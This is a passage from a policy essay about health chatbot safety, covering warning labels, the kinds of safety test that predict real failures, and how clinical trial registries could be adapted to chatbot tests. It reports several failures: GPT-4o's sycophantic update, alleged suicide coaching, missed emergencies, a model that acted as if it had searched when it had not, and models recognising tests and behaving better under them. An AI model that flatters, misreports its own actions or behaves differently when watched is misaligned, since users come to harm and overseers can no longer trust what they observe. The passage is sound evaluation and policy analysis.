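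These ranges overlap almost completely, but the study could have missed a real effect. The scenarios with and without disclaimers differed in other ways, the wording of the disclaimers varied, and everyone saw the scenarios in the same order. The 89% came from an answer saying that heartburn is never dangerous. Three-quarters of the participants thought that advice was inaccurate, and they may have looked for a second opinion for that reason, whether or not they noticed the disclaimer.

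The position of a disclaimer doesn't seem to matter much. In *The Transparency Trap* (2026), Todkar collected 378 ratings from 52 people, who read short passages with a disclaimer at the top, a disclaimer at the end in small or bold type, or no disclaimer. Position made no significant difference to how much people said the disclaimer had influenced them. But this measure is doubtful, because on a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the influence of disclaimers that weren't there at 3.12 on average, and the bold ones at only 3.40. The participants were also unusually well educated. Todkar suggests that some people trust an AI system more when it admits its limits, which is plausible, but the evidence is a few written comments.

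The clearest null result comes from a slightly older study unrelated to health. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, Peters and Scharlau (2025) ran four experiments in which a total of 131 people classified images with the help of advice they believed came from an AI system. The researchers told a randomly chosen group to stay sceptical and check each piece of advice. This group accepted 44% of the wrong advice, compared with 46% in the other group, and performed no better overall. It also gained slightly less from the correct advice.

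That last finding resembles the varenicline problem on a small scale, since a general instruction to be suspicious gives people no way to tell good advice from bad. But the participants saw the instruction only once, before they began, and a wrong answer cost them at most a bonus payment. Peters and Scharlau mention another study in which a disclaimer that stayed on the screen did reduce excessive reliance on AI. So it's too early to conclude that warnings on chatbots can't work. The warnings in these experiments were vague, and none gave a failure rate.

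### Rewriting "may make mistakes"

Many chat windows display a warning that the assistant may make mistakes, which is also true of every doctor and encyclopedia. Users can't tell from this warning which answers to doubt, how much to doubt them or what to do, so even those who believe it are no better at predicting failures.

A better warning needs a number that applies to the user's product and question. HealthDay's *Study finds AI chatbots can give misleading health advice* (2026) reported that researchers judged 19.6% of chatbot answers to health questions "highly problematic". According to AONL's *Study shows AI chatbots give inaccurate medical information half of the time*, the study covered five companies' chatbots and asked about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. A warning that "one in five answers is dangerous" would get attention, but someone with chest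 pain could not learn from that average how her chatbot performs on her question.

The Mount Sinai finding that ChatGPT Health recommended too little care in 52% of emergencies is more suitable, because it concerns one product and one decision. For that version of the product, a warning could read:

> In a safety test, this chatbot recommended too little care in about half of medical emergencies. If you have chest pain or trouble breathing, call 911 now, even if the chatbot says you can wait.

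The first sentence names a specific failure and how common it was. The second gives an action that doesn't depend on the chatbot being right. The two symptoms are only examples, and a deployer should choose symptoms from the cases its own product missed. Denecke and Gabarron similarly recommend warnings that fit the symptom and include what the user should do. The warning should appear only when someone asks about symptoms, because users would soon stop noticing it if it also appeared under recipes.

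The words "of medical emergencies" are easy to leave out, but they matter a great deal. Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot about symptoms and 20 of them have an emergency. If the chatbot misses half of the emergencies, it fails 10 people, or 1% of everyone who asked. The company could truthfully advertise that its chatbot did not miss an emergency for 99% of users.

The relevant figure is one in two for someone with crushing chest pain but closer to one in 100 for someone with a mild cold, who might be wrong to give up a useful source of advice because of the larger figure. A rule should therefore specify which group the percentage refers to, and the full label should give both figures, along with how often the chatbot gives useful help. How a deployer should produce these figures belongs in the device summary.

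A trial of this warning would need to check that it leads more people to call an ambulance in an emergency without discouraging people with minor problems from asking questions the chatbot answers well. The warning should carry the date of the test it is based on and lapse when the deployer replaces the model, unless a new test gives a similar result. The mistaken drug warning stayed in place for seven years, which was a long time even for a drug whose formula never changed. A chatbot's failure rate might be out of date within weeks.

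## Choosing safety tests that predict failures in real use

The sample warning about missed emergencies is based on a test with invented patients. The warning would help people only if ChatGPT Health fails real patients in much the same way, and even a test done carefully and honestly may not show that. One way to judge a type of test is to look back at known failures and ask whether its results would have let an outsider predict them, if the company had published those results beforehand.

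### Two failures that the published tests missed

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it sycophantic, or too quick to flatter users and agree with them. The updated model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions, which is dangerous when people consult it about leaving a job or a marriage. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. By April 27 the company could see that something was wrong, and on April 28 it began withdrawing the update.

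OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company tested a model update before releasing it. OpenAI ran automated tests of maths, coding, chat and personality, as well as safety tests that dealt mostly with malicious users but included some questions about suicide and health. It also tried the update on a small number of users. The scores were good and the users liked the new version, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the other signs were positive.

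The public learned much less. OpenAI writes system cards for big launches, but it considered this update subtle, so it made no announcement beforehand. It later admitted that its release notes had too little detail. Publishing all the test scores would probably have reassured people, because a flattering chatbot does well in a trial that counts thumbs-up ratings. Publishing the testers' doubts and a list of untested behaviours would have been more useful. A researcher who read that sycophancy was untested could have described a foolish plan to the new model on its first day and checked whether the reply was critical.

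The other failure developed over months. In August 2025, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had coached him in planning his suicide. OpenAI published its admission about long conversations on the same day.

OpenAI did some testing with longer exchanges before it released GPT-4o in 2024. The model's system card describes 65 testers holding live voice conversations of several turns and lists self-harm among the topics they covered, but a list of topics doesn't show how often the model failed. A relevant figure appeared in GPT-5's system card in August 2025, more than a year after GPT-4o's release and after Adam's death. According to PPC Land's account of the lawsuit, GPT-4o succeeded in 100% of self-harm tests that used a single prompt but only 73.5% of those that used several turns. The complaint, which Tech Policy Press quotes, argues that OpenAI tested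 safety almost entirely with isolated prompts.

These are one side's claims in a lawsuit. The longer tests may also have contained harder cases. Still, if OpenAI had published such a figure with GPT-4o, outsiders would have had the warning more than a year earlier.

Outside research could also have been falsely reassuring. On the day the Raines sued, the RAND Corporation published a study of how ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude answer questions about suicide. Fortune (2025) reported that the chatbots generally avoided answering the most dangerous questions but were inconsistent on less extreme ones. They may well respond this way to a user's first question but not to the two-hundredth.

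OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 messages in Adam's conversations as self-harm content, according to Fortune. To inform his parents adequately, OpenAI would therefore have had to publish what the product did after flagging a message, as well as how sensitive the filter was.

After GPT-5's launch, OpenAI built tests for emotional reliance and for signs of delusions, psychosis or mania, and ran them on the version of GPT-5 that people used in August. That version passed 50.7% of the emotional reliance tests and 27.3% of the tests for delusions, psychosis or mania. The October version passed 97.6% and 92.6%. OpenAI couldn't have published the August scores at launch, when they would have been a clear warning, because it hadn't built the tests yet.

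The improvement is probably real, but its size is doubtful. A new model that failed just as often, but on different cases, would have looked better on tests built around earlier models' failures. According to The Decoder, OpenAI also said the new version was more than 95% reliable in longer, more challenging conversations. Readers would need to know how long those conversations were to judge that figure.

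### Exam questions and invented cases

Both failures involved ordinary people talking to a product, often for a long time. The main kinds of test differ in how closely they reproduce that situation. The table lists them from least to most realistic.

| Kind of test | What is real | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | The model | Anything that depends on the user |
| Vignette tests | The model or the whole product | Vague or mistaken descriptions, and what happens after the first answer |
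| Simulated conversations | The model or product, over many messages | Behaviour that the simulated user doesn't reproduce |
| Trials with human users | The people, and sometimes their problems | Rare failures |
| Samples of real conversations | The people, their problems and the product | What happened to the person afterwards |

Exam questions supply the relevant facts and have agreed answers, so they are a good test of whether a model knows some medicine or law. A high score is poor evidence that the model will give good advice, though, because a worried person may leave out the most important fact.

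Vignette tests come a little closer to real use. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, wrote 30 medical scenarios, each with one version that gave only symptoms and history and another that added findings such as lab results. They presented each version under 16 conditions, which varied factors such as the patient's race, sex and barriers to care, and collected 960 answers. They compared ChatGPT Health's advice with the correct level of urgency on a four-step scale, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department.

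ChatGPT Health recognised classic emergencies such as strokes and severe allergic reactions. But it told patients with impending respiratory failure, or with a life-threatening complication of diabetes, to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Pulse reported that the tool also judged only 35% of non-urgent cases correctly, so it did not consistently underestimate urgency.

Playing down the symptoms pushed the AI's recommendations strongly towards less urgent care, with an odds ratio of 11.7, according to Epocrates. For example, if a case had a 20% chance of getting a less urgent recommendation, that ratio would raise the chance to about 75%. A tester can find this sort of weakness by changing one detail and keeping the rest of the case the same, which is much harder to do with real conversations.

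The headline figure of 52% is less reliable because it depends on which emergencies the researchers chose, and 30 scenarios can't include many. With more strokes and fewer diabetic emergencies, the figure would probably have been lower. So the test is good evidence that ChatGPT Health misses certain emergencies, but not that it misses half of the emergencies real users bring to it.

Safety tests would better predict failures in real use if they included each kind of case in proportion to how often it really occurs. *Generating Population-Linked Case Vignettes From Nationwide Triage Data* describes building vignettes from the records of Germany's medical on-call service. Many vignette tests would still consist of one message and one reply. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* lists this format among its own limits because it can't show whether a model would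 ask for missing information, as a good nurse would.

### Simulated conversations

Testers can check more than a chatbot's first reply by having another AI model play the user. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ran 32,555 conversations between a simulated teenager and 18 chatbots. Twelve clinicians helped design the test, which began with 106 scenarios on topics such as suicide, medication and attachment to the chatbot. Each conversation lasted up to 20 exchanges, and a second AI model judged the chatbot's replies against 22 safety criteria.

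When a chatbot refused a request, the researchers copied the conversation up to that point and continued it in separate versions, including one where the teenager accepted the refusal and another where the teenager pushed back with emotional pressure. Pushing back raised failure rates by 11.9 percentage points on substance misuse, 11.8 on mental health diagnosis and 9.7 on medication advice, and the increases occurred in more than 80% of the chatbots. Some of the chatbots' saved reasoning suggests a cause. When a chatbot noticed a risk but skipped a step the criteria required, it nearly always mentioned in its reasoning that the teenager had refused help.

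Mock and colleagues also ran the scenarios with extra instructions stating that the user was 13 to 17 years old and that safety came first. The overall failure rate fell from 43.3% to 24.9%. Failures involving emotional dependence fell from 54% to 15%, but failures to respond to indirect signs of suicide risk stayed at 52%. Instructions seem able to stop a model from doing something they specifically mention, but do much less to help it recognize what a user only implies.

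The researchers counted a chatbot as failing a criterion in a scenario if it failed in any version of that scenario, so testing more versions could raise the 43.3% failure rate but not lower it. They also tested the models without the protections that a product like ChatGPT adds for teenagers, and no real teenagers checked whether the simulated ones were believable. For these reasons, the rate does not measure a teenager's chance of getting a bad answer. The AI judge matched the majority of clinicians on 91% of judgements, but most of those judgements concerned whether a criterion applied. The researchers could compare only 58 judgements of whether a reply was good enough, and agreement on those was moderate.

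### Trials with human users

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, found that people can do badly at a task with help from a chatbot that does well on it alone. They gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical situations and asked what might be wrong and where to go for help. Some used one of three chatbots, assigned at random, and the rest used whatever source they liked.

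When the researchers gave the models the same situations directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time. People using those models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right level of care less than 44.2% of the time, no better than people without them. Healthcare Brew (2026) summarized this as the models triaging users incorrectly most of the time. Users often left out relevant details or failed to pick the right suggestion from the chatbot's answer.

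Someone who had seen only the 94.9% would have made a very poor prediction. Bean and colleagues also found that tests with simulated patients did not predict how real people performed. This is a serious objection to treating a simulated failure rate as a real one. It applies less to SAFE-Teen's comparison between a teenager who accepts a refusal and one who argues, because the same simulator played both.

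The participants only imagined being ill, and the chatbots, which included GPT-4o, are now old. Newer models may be better at asking for details that people leave out. In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji argues that the decisive test is how chatbots perform in real triage, where human clinicians still do better.

The Chinese hospital trial involved real patients seeking treatment. Chen and colleagues found no evidence that access to the chatbot worsened short-term outcomes. Patients with access were 1.2 percentage points less likely to return to the hospital within two weeks, though chance could explain the difference. But only 17% of them used the chatbot, and a dangerous error affecting one user in a thousand would probably not have shown up in the averages.

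### Donated conversations

The best public evidence on ordinary use comes from donated chat histories. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) paid 1,252 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to donate all their conversations for *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, a study from October. A program on each user's computer first removed names and other personal details. The conversations ran from December 2022 to February 2026, and 15,555 of them were about health.

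The researchers used an AI model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, to score the safety of ChatGPT's answers from 1 to 7, based on how likely harm was, how severe it could be and whether the answer included adequate safeguards. They gave each conversation the score of its worst answer and called it high-risk if that score was 3 or lower.

About one in five conversations was high-risk, ranging from 20.6% in Nigeria to 26.3% in Pakistan. The most common score was 7, so ChatGPT usually did well. But in each country, more than half of the users who had asked about health had at least one high-risk conversation. The share of conversations that were high-risk also varied by subject, from 8% to 12% for general health information, to 33% to 40% for symptoms and 40% to 48% for questions about managing a condition. A person with symptoms who saw only the overall average would underestimate the risk.

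One of the researchers read 128 of the high-risk conversations to see what had gone wrong. ChatGPT gave incorrect or harmful advice in 61 of them, and in 56 it failed to refer the user to a professional or played down the urgency. In one case, it listed only harmless causes for chest pain during exertion. In another, it offered to calculate calorie needs for a severely malnourished person without suggesting that they see a doctor.

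Roy Chowdhury and Garimella then tested how much the user's history mattered. In 5,657 of the conversations, the user had mentioned something relevant to their health, such as an illness or a medicine, in an earlier conversation. They compiled these facts into a profile and asked the judge to rescore the same answers for that person. The high-risk share rose from 29.3% to 44.9% overall, and by 13 to 17 percentage points in each country. About a quarter of the conversations that had looked safe no longer looked safe with the profile included.

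Fitness advice changed most, with increases of 26 to 30 points. For example, ChatGPT recommended heavy lifting to someone whose earlier conversations mentioned surgery on the small intestine. The advice would suit most healthy adults, but it could give this person a serious hernia. A test vignette that included no personal history would not reveal this danger.

ChatGPT couldn't always see earlier conversations, especially before it had a memory feature, so the increase is a better measure of the danger to users than of the model's carelessness. A judge that has read a list of someone's illnesses may also be more likely to rate a response as dangerous. The scores for likelihood, severity and safeguards all moved towards greater risk, but the same judge produced all three. A stronger check would be to give the judge a different user's profile and see whether the scores shifted as much.

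Newer versions of ChatGPT were not always safer. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, the high-risk rate rose from 10.9% to 28.9% in India and from 6.2% to 34.6% in Brazil, and it also rose in Nigeria and Pakistan. With GPT-5.2 it fell to 13.8% in India and 10.0% in Nigeria but was still 29.7% in Brazil and 23.7% in Pakistan, though the GPT-5.2 figures come from as few as 30 conversations in a country. Differences in who used each version can't fully explain the rise, because among 240 people who took health questions to both GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the rate was 19.0% with GPT-5 and 27.8% with GPT-5.1.

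Part of the trend could come from the scoring, because a longer conversation has more chances to contain one bad answer. The researchers suggest that newer models may keep people talking for longer, which could raise the rate even if individual answers were no worse. They also mention that newer models may refuse less often. Any improvement on OpenAI's own tests did not appear in these results.

The study's greatest weakness is that no doctor scored the answers. The researcher who read the 128 conversations found a concrete fault in every one, but was looking for reasons they were risky. This check also can't reveal dangerous answers that the judge missed. Nobody measured whether the users came to harm or whether a search engine would have served them better. The participants were paid online workers, and in India and Pakistan they were mostly young men. The one-in-five figure is therefore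 rough, and the large differences between subjects are more trustworthy.

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella did not need OpenAI's permission for this. They used ChatGPT's ordinary export feature and paid the participants, and a regulator could do the same.

### Predicting a new model's failures from old conversations

Donated conversations can reveal a failure only after people have encountered it. OpenAI researchers tried to use past conversations to predict failures before release (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*). They took real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next answer. An AI grader counted the failures, and the researchers compared the failure rates with those after release. They studied about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. For GPT-5.4, they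 fixed their main predictions before looking at the real rates.

Many of the published scores in OpenAI's system cards come from challenging prompts, which are real messages that earlier models handled badly. In a comparison of testing methods, these prompts predicted the right direction 54% of the time, barely better than chance, when the real rate of a failure rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Replaying ordinary conversations predicted the right direction 92% of the time for the same kinds of failure.

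The method was less accurate at predicting exact rates. Most predictions were within a factor of two to five. The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21. It was for a failure in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The researchers attribute most of their largest errors to differences between their test setup and the real product.

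On average, the method was also no better than guessing that GPT-5.4 would fail as often as the model before it. It beat that guess in 8 of the 11 categories where the failure rate changed substantially. So a deployer that published its current product's measured failure rates would give outsiders a decent first guess about the next version, as long as little changed.

Models are also less likely to recognise a test that replays real conversations, which matters because a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort test material from real use, it labelled at least 98.9% of the material from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. The traditional tests mostly covered coding, maths and alignment, not medical vignettes, but a neat case history with vital signs may look just as artificial.

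The published work has large gaps on advice. The researchers left out conversations with attached files, such as an uploaded lab report, and Temporary Chats, which people may choose for their most private questions. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) lists categories that include self-harm, emotional reliance and made-up facts, but none specifically for bad medical, legal or financial advice. The new model also writes only one answer, so the method can't show how the user would have reacted. But that answer can come at any point in a conversation, so it is easy to test a model on the two-hundredth message of a real one.

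Outsiders can use the same method with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent data. Predictions from WildChat about which of two models would fail less often were right 63.9% of the time. But about two-thirds of the conversations that Sheahan and Carroll used had no more than two user messages, so those would be little help in predicting what happens in long conversations.

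OpenAI also searches for failures that nobody has thought to test. In another post, it described using AI judges to find past conversations in which the user's mood worsened. These conversations were roughly twice as likely to contain a breach of the company's rules for its models. This is a sensible way to find annoying or obstructive behaviour, but it might well have missed the flattery of April 2025, which many users enjoyed.

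### What a disclosed test should include

A rule should require results from both ordinary conversations and deliberately difficult ones. Ordinary conversations show how often a product fails, but they contain few emergencies. If one health conversation in 5,000 concerned a particular kind of overdose, the 15,555 donated ones would include about three. Deliberately difficult conversations are better for finding rare dangers. In its card for GPT-5.1, OpenAI drew a similar distinction between measurements from live use and tests closer to a worst case.

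Deployers should test the product that people use, with its instructions, filters, banners and memory switched on. SAFE-Teen's extra instructions alone cut failures by about two-fifths, so the bare model's score could be far from the score of a product built on it. The test should also cover every model version the product uses. In the donated conversations, the smaller GPT-5-mini had high-risk rates of 30% to 41%, compared with 19% to 24% for GPT-5. A company that tested only its best model would not measure the risk to users who get another version.

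For long conversations, the deployer should report results at several lengths, perhaps after one, 20 and 100 messages, using similar cases at each length. Otherwise readers can't tell whether a lower score comes from longer conversations or harder questions, as with the 73.5% figure for GPT-4o.

Some of the simulated or human users in these tests should be uncooperative. For each case, one user could accept the chatbot's advice, another could argue with it, and a third could play down the symptoms or refuse to see a doctor. A parent or clinic would learn much more from comparing these users' results than from a single average for cooperative users.

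A deployer can test whether its product uses earlier conversations by asking the same question with and without an important fact in one of them. For example, a user could mention kidney disease on Monday and ask about painkillers on Thursday. The deployer can use invented histories, so it need not read anyone's private chats. If the product's answer doesn't account for the kidney disease, the deployer could use the label to tell users to repeat their conditions every time they ask about a medicine.

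Results by group take the most work to produce, because each group needs enough cases to compare. A test with 500 cases and a 5% failure rate has 25 failures, which is only two or three for each of ten groups, too few for a comparison. A deployer could start with the kinds of advice people seek most and the groups it has reason to worry about, and name the ones it left out. In the donated conversations, the high-risk rate was about the same for women and men in India, Brazil and Pakistan, but in Nigeria it was 27.7% for women and 10.0% for men.

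## Registering safety tests before the results are known: the trial registry

A deployer that breaks its results down by group, kind of advice and conversation length will have dozens of figures, and some of them will look good by luck. If the deployer chooses which ones to publish after seeing them, readers can get a false picture even if every published figure is accurate. Trial registries are meant to prevent this by having researchers commit in advance to a measure and to posting the result, whatever it is.

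### How luck becomes a good result

Suppose a company adds a line to its chatbot's standing instructions telling it to be careful with suicidal users, and the line has no effect. The company runs 20 tests, each on a separate set of conversations, comparing the answers with and without the line. The line passes a test if luck would produce such a large improvement only 5% of the time, a common standard in medicine. The useless line therefore has a 95% chance of failing each test. The chance that it fails all 20 is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the chance that it passes at least one is about 64%.

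One pass and 19 failures is what we would expect from a safeguard that doesn't work, but the pass looks like decent evidence if the company publishes it alone. The 64% figure holds only if the tests are independent, and it would be lower if they shared many of the same conversations. A lone pass can also be published without any dishonesty if twenty teams each run one test and the 19 whose tests fail move on to something else.

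The same thing can happen within a single test, through outcome switching. A company could plan to measure how often a crisis banner appears, find no improvement, and report instead that the answers had become warmer. If it recorded 20 measures, it would have up to 20 chances to find an improvement by luck.

A drug trial can take years, but a company can rerun a chatbot test in an afternoon, so AI developers have far more opportunities to pick the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) documents this practice on Chatbot Arena, a popular website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The organisers let a few developers test many versions privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. In the researchers' simulation, picking the best of ten versions raised the score by about 100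 points.

Some of that gain may be real, since one version can be better than the others. But the version with the published score was not guaranteed to be the one the public could use. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes with these developers and had its own models on the site, so they had an interest in the outcome. Their first recommendation, that developers should not be able to withdraw a score after submitting a model, was still sensible.

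### How ClinicalTrials.gov works

Congress ordered the creation of ClinicalTrials.gov in 1997, and the site opened in 2000, but at first the law required few trials to register. In 2005 a group of leading medical journals made registration a condition of publication, which helped, although some unregistered trials still got into print. The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 then required the people responsible for most trials of FDA-regulated drugs and devices to register them and post the results.

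The US federal regulation *Clinical Trials Registration and Results Information Submission* (eCFR, 2016) requires each registry entry to describe the treatment, the trial's design, the planned number of participants and who can take part. The entry must also name the primary outcome, which is the main measure of success. An antidepressant trial might name the change in patients' scores on a depression scale after eight weeks.

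American law allows a trial to be registered up to 21 days after the first participant enrols. This does little harm in a trial that lasts two years, because nobody knows the result after three weeks. The same grace period would defeat the purpose of registering a chatbot test, because the company could finish the test, read the result and then decide whether to register it.

Results are due within a year of the last measurement of the primary outcome, even if the trial stopped early. They include how many people started and finished in each group, the figures for every primary and secondary outcome, and tables of deaths and other serious harms. The company must also submit the trial's protocol and statistical plan, with amendments, though it may black out trade secrets. It has to label each outcome as primary, secondary, otherwise planned or added afterwards, so readers can tell whether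 it switched outcomes. A company seeking approval for its product can delay the results by up to two years, and anyone with a good reason can ask for more time.

The fixed form produces fuller reports than journals do. Riveros, Dechartres and colleagues (2013), in *Timing and Completeness of Trial Results Posted at ClinicalTrials.gov*, took a random sample of about 600 drug trials with posted results and found no journal article for half of them. They compared 202 trials that had both, and found that the registry gave the number of serious harms in each group for 99% of the trials and the articles for 63%. The sample included only trials whose sponsors had posted results, so it can't show how many other trials went unreported. But a writer can leave serious harms out of an article more easily than out of a form with a box for them, and a system card is much more like an article.

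### Trials before and after the law

The best evidence that the law changed anything comes from Zou, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval*. They traced 142 efficacy trials of the 37 new drugs for neurological and psychiatric conditions that the FDA approved between 2005 and 2014. They knew each trial's results from the FDA's reviews, so they could check whether anyone had published those results and whether the article agreed with the FDA's review.

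The law applied to 41 of the trials, and the other 101 predated it. Of the earlier trials, 64% were registered and 10% had results on ClinicalTrials.gov. Both figures rose to 100% for the trials the law covered.

All 107 favourable trials appeared in journals with an accurate conclusion. Of the 29 trials from before the law that the FDA judged negative or unclear, ten never appeared in a journal and seven appeared with a misleading conclusion, so doctors could not have learned about those 17 properly from the journals. After the law there were only six such trials, and all were published, one with a misleading conclusion.

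If the law had changed nothing, chance alone would still produce a split at least as favourable as 17 of 29 against 1 of 6 about 8% of the time. The researchers' own test, which also includes the favourable trials, gave a stronger result, but six trials are too few for any method to give much certainty. The figures for registration and posting are far more reliable, though they mostly show that companies did what the law required. A company can post a result in a registry and still mislead the doctors who read about it elsewhere.

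The journals' policy and public campaigns may also have contributed. The study covered only drugs that the FDA approved. A company that abandons a drug after three bad trials may have even more to hide, and none of those trials could appear in this sample. A study of chatbots would have the same limitation if it covered only the safeguards that companies decided to keep.

### Switched outcomes and disappearing benefits

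One of the misleading articles in the sample shows how outcome switching can work. It concerned Savella, a drug for fibromyalgia, which causes widespread pain. According to the article, both doses significantly improved pain and other symptoms. The FDA's reviewers found that the benefit came from patients' ratings of how they felt overall, and that neither pain nor physical function improved significantly when considered separately.

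Registration lets others catch researchers who switch outcomes, though it doesn't stop the switching. In *COMPare* (2019), Ben Goldacre and colleagues at Oxford checked 67 trials published over six weeks in 2015 by five leading medical journals, all of which had endorsed rules against this practice. On average, researchers reported 58% of the outcomes they had specified in advance and added about five others per trial without disclosing the change. Goldacre's team wrote letters correcting 58 of the trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters.

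Registered trials may also be less likely to find that a treatment works. In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (2015), Kaplan and Irvin examined 55 large American trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 found a significant benefit, compared with two of the 25 published later, when researchers had to declare their main outcome in advance.

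Some of this drop probably has nothing to do with registration. Ordinary treatment for heart disease improved over those decades, which made it harder for a new drug to do better. But if even part of the drop came from researchers no longer being free to choose their outcomes, many of the earlier successes were weaker than they looked. A regulator who introduces a registry for chatbot tests should expect published results to get worse at first, and shouldn't conclude that the chatbots themselves have become worse.

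### Missing results and rare penalties

Trials in general have a worse record than the perfect one among approved drugs. In April 2026 the FDA announced that 29.6% of the studies very likely to fall under the law had no results on ClinicalTrials.gov. On March 30 it had written to more than 2,200 companies and researchers, responsible for over 3,000 trials, asking them to comply voluntarily.

Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, accused companies of suppressing bad results. Wicks and Clissold (2026), in *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't*, give a different explanation. In their experience as lawyers in this field, people usually miss the deadline because staff have left, nobody knew whose job it was, or the company no longer exists. Lawyers who advise such companies might be expected to take a charitable view, but Califf, Cutler and colleagues (2025), writing as FDA officials,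 describe similar confusion in *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results*. They also note that universities comply less well than industry, which fits poorly with the idea that commercial secrecy explains most of the noncompliance.

The confusion is understandable. Califf and colleagues estimate that the law's reporting duties apply to fewer than 15% of the registered studies that began between 2017 and early 2023. The others include observational studies and early safety trials, which people often register voluntarily. A registry for chatbots could avoid much of this confusion by applying one rule to every entry.

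The FDA has seldom used its powers. By April 2026 it had sent 232 preliminary notices since 2013 and eight formal ones since 2021, according to Wicks and Clissold. It can fine offenders up to $10,000 a day, but *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results* (Al-Faruque, 2026) found no fines in the previous five years. In November, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026) reported that the agency had sent letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex, in October. It's hard to know whether this is the start of stricter enforcement. Makary resigned as commissioner in May, and his temporary successor has since resigned too, according to *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner* (Bascom and Cooper, 2026).

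Califf and colleagues call the notices very effective for the trials that receive them. UAEM, a campaign group that has criticised the FDA for never fining anyone, agrees that they usually bring compliance. Yet the agency has used the formal version on only a handful of trials out of thousands, even though notices cost it little.

Drug companies seeking FDA approval are more likely to meet the deadline, probably because they badly want that approval and the agency is already examining their trials. A chatbot company normally needs no approval, so it is more like the people who ignore the deadline. A law could give the company a reason to comply by letting it advertise a safeguard's success rate only if the figure came from a registered test.

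A registry could also automatically mark a result as overdue the day after its deadline. Oxford's Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science already does something like this for clinical trials. Its website, *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, lists overdue trials by sponsor because the FDA does not publicly track compliance. The institute can do this only because the trials are registered. No one outside the companies knows how many chatbot safety tests they run, so outsiders cannot calculate what share go unreported.

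### Why registries miss most medical AI

A rule can also fail by covering the wrong kind of test. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) looked for registered trials of every AI device that the FDA had authorised by December 5, 2025, and found them for 34 of the 1,357 devices, or 2.5%. Twelve had posted results. Only three had a trial whose main measure was an outcome that matters directly to patients, such as survival or serious illness, and most of the others measured accuracy. In radiology, which accounts for more than three-quarters of the devices, three of 1,059 had a registered trial.

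The true number is probably somewhat higher, because the researchers took the links to trials from the FDA's summary pages for the devices and would have missed any trial those pages didn't mention.

The makers of the other 1,323 devices did not necessarily break the law. For devices, the law mainly covers studies that follow people forward in time and compare their health with that of a control group. Testing X-ray-reading software on a few thousand stored images does not meet that definition. Many devices need only be substantially equivalent to an existing product to reach the market, so their makers may have no reason to run a trial.

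Nearly all the chatbot tests in system cards would fall outside the registration duty for the same reason, since nobody enrols in a vignette test or a simulated conversation. Simply extending the 2007 law to health chatbots would therefore require almost none of these tests to be registered. A legislature would need to define the duty by the claim a test supports, such as the claim that a safeguard detects suicidal users, whether or not people take part.

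AI researchers have started to call for advance registration of safety tests. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) describes the practice as "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation, and reports that the choice of scoring method can create or reverse an apparent safety finding. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) lists the choices a researcher can adjust until a result appears, including the model, the prompt wording and the randomness settings. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting AI tests, covers whether the developers published a dated plan before they built the test. None of these papers creates a legal duty, so a company with an embarrassing result can ignore them.

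### An entry for a chatbot test

A registry entry could fit on one page. This invented example covers a crisis banner like the one in ChatGPT Health, which disappeared when a suicidal patient also supplied normal lab results.

| Field | Example | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Product and version | Health chatbot 4.2, with its instructions, filters and memory switched on | Testing one version and releasing another |
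| Safeguard | Banner linking to a crisis line | Crediting the banner with the model's good answers |
| Cases | 400 conversations with a suicidal user and 400 harmless ones, half of each with normal lab results | Dropping the hard cases afterwards |
| Main measures | The banner's sensitivity and false alarm rate | Outcome switching |
| Scoring | Software records whether the banner appeared with the next answer | Changing the grader to suit the result |
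| Pass mark | Sensitivity of at least 95%, false alarm rate of at most 2% | Moving the mark after the test |
| Dates | Entry on March 1, test on March 8, result due by April 7 or on release, whichever comes first | Registering late or never reporting |
| Result | Raw counts for both measures, or the reason the test stopped | Burying a failure |

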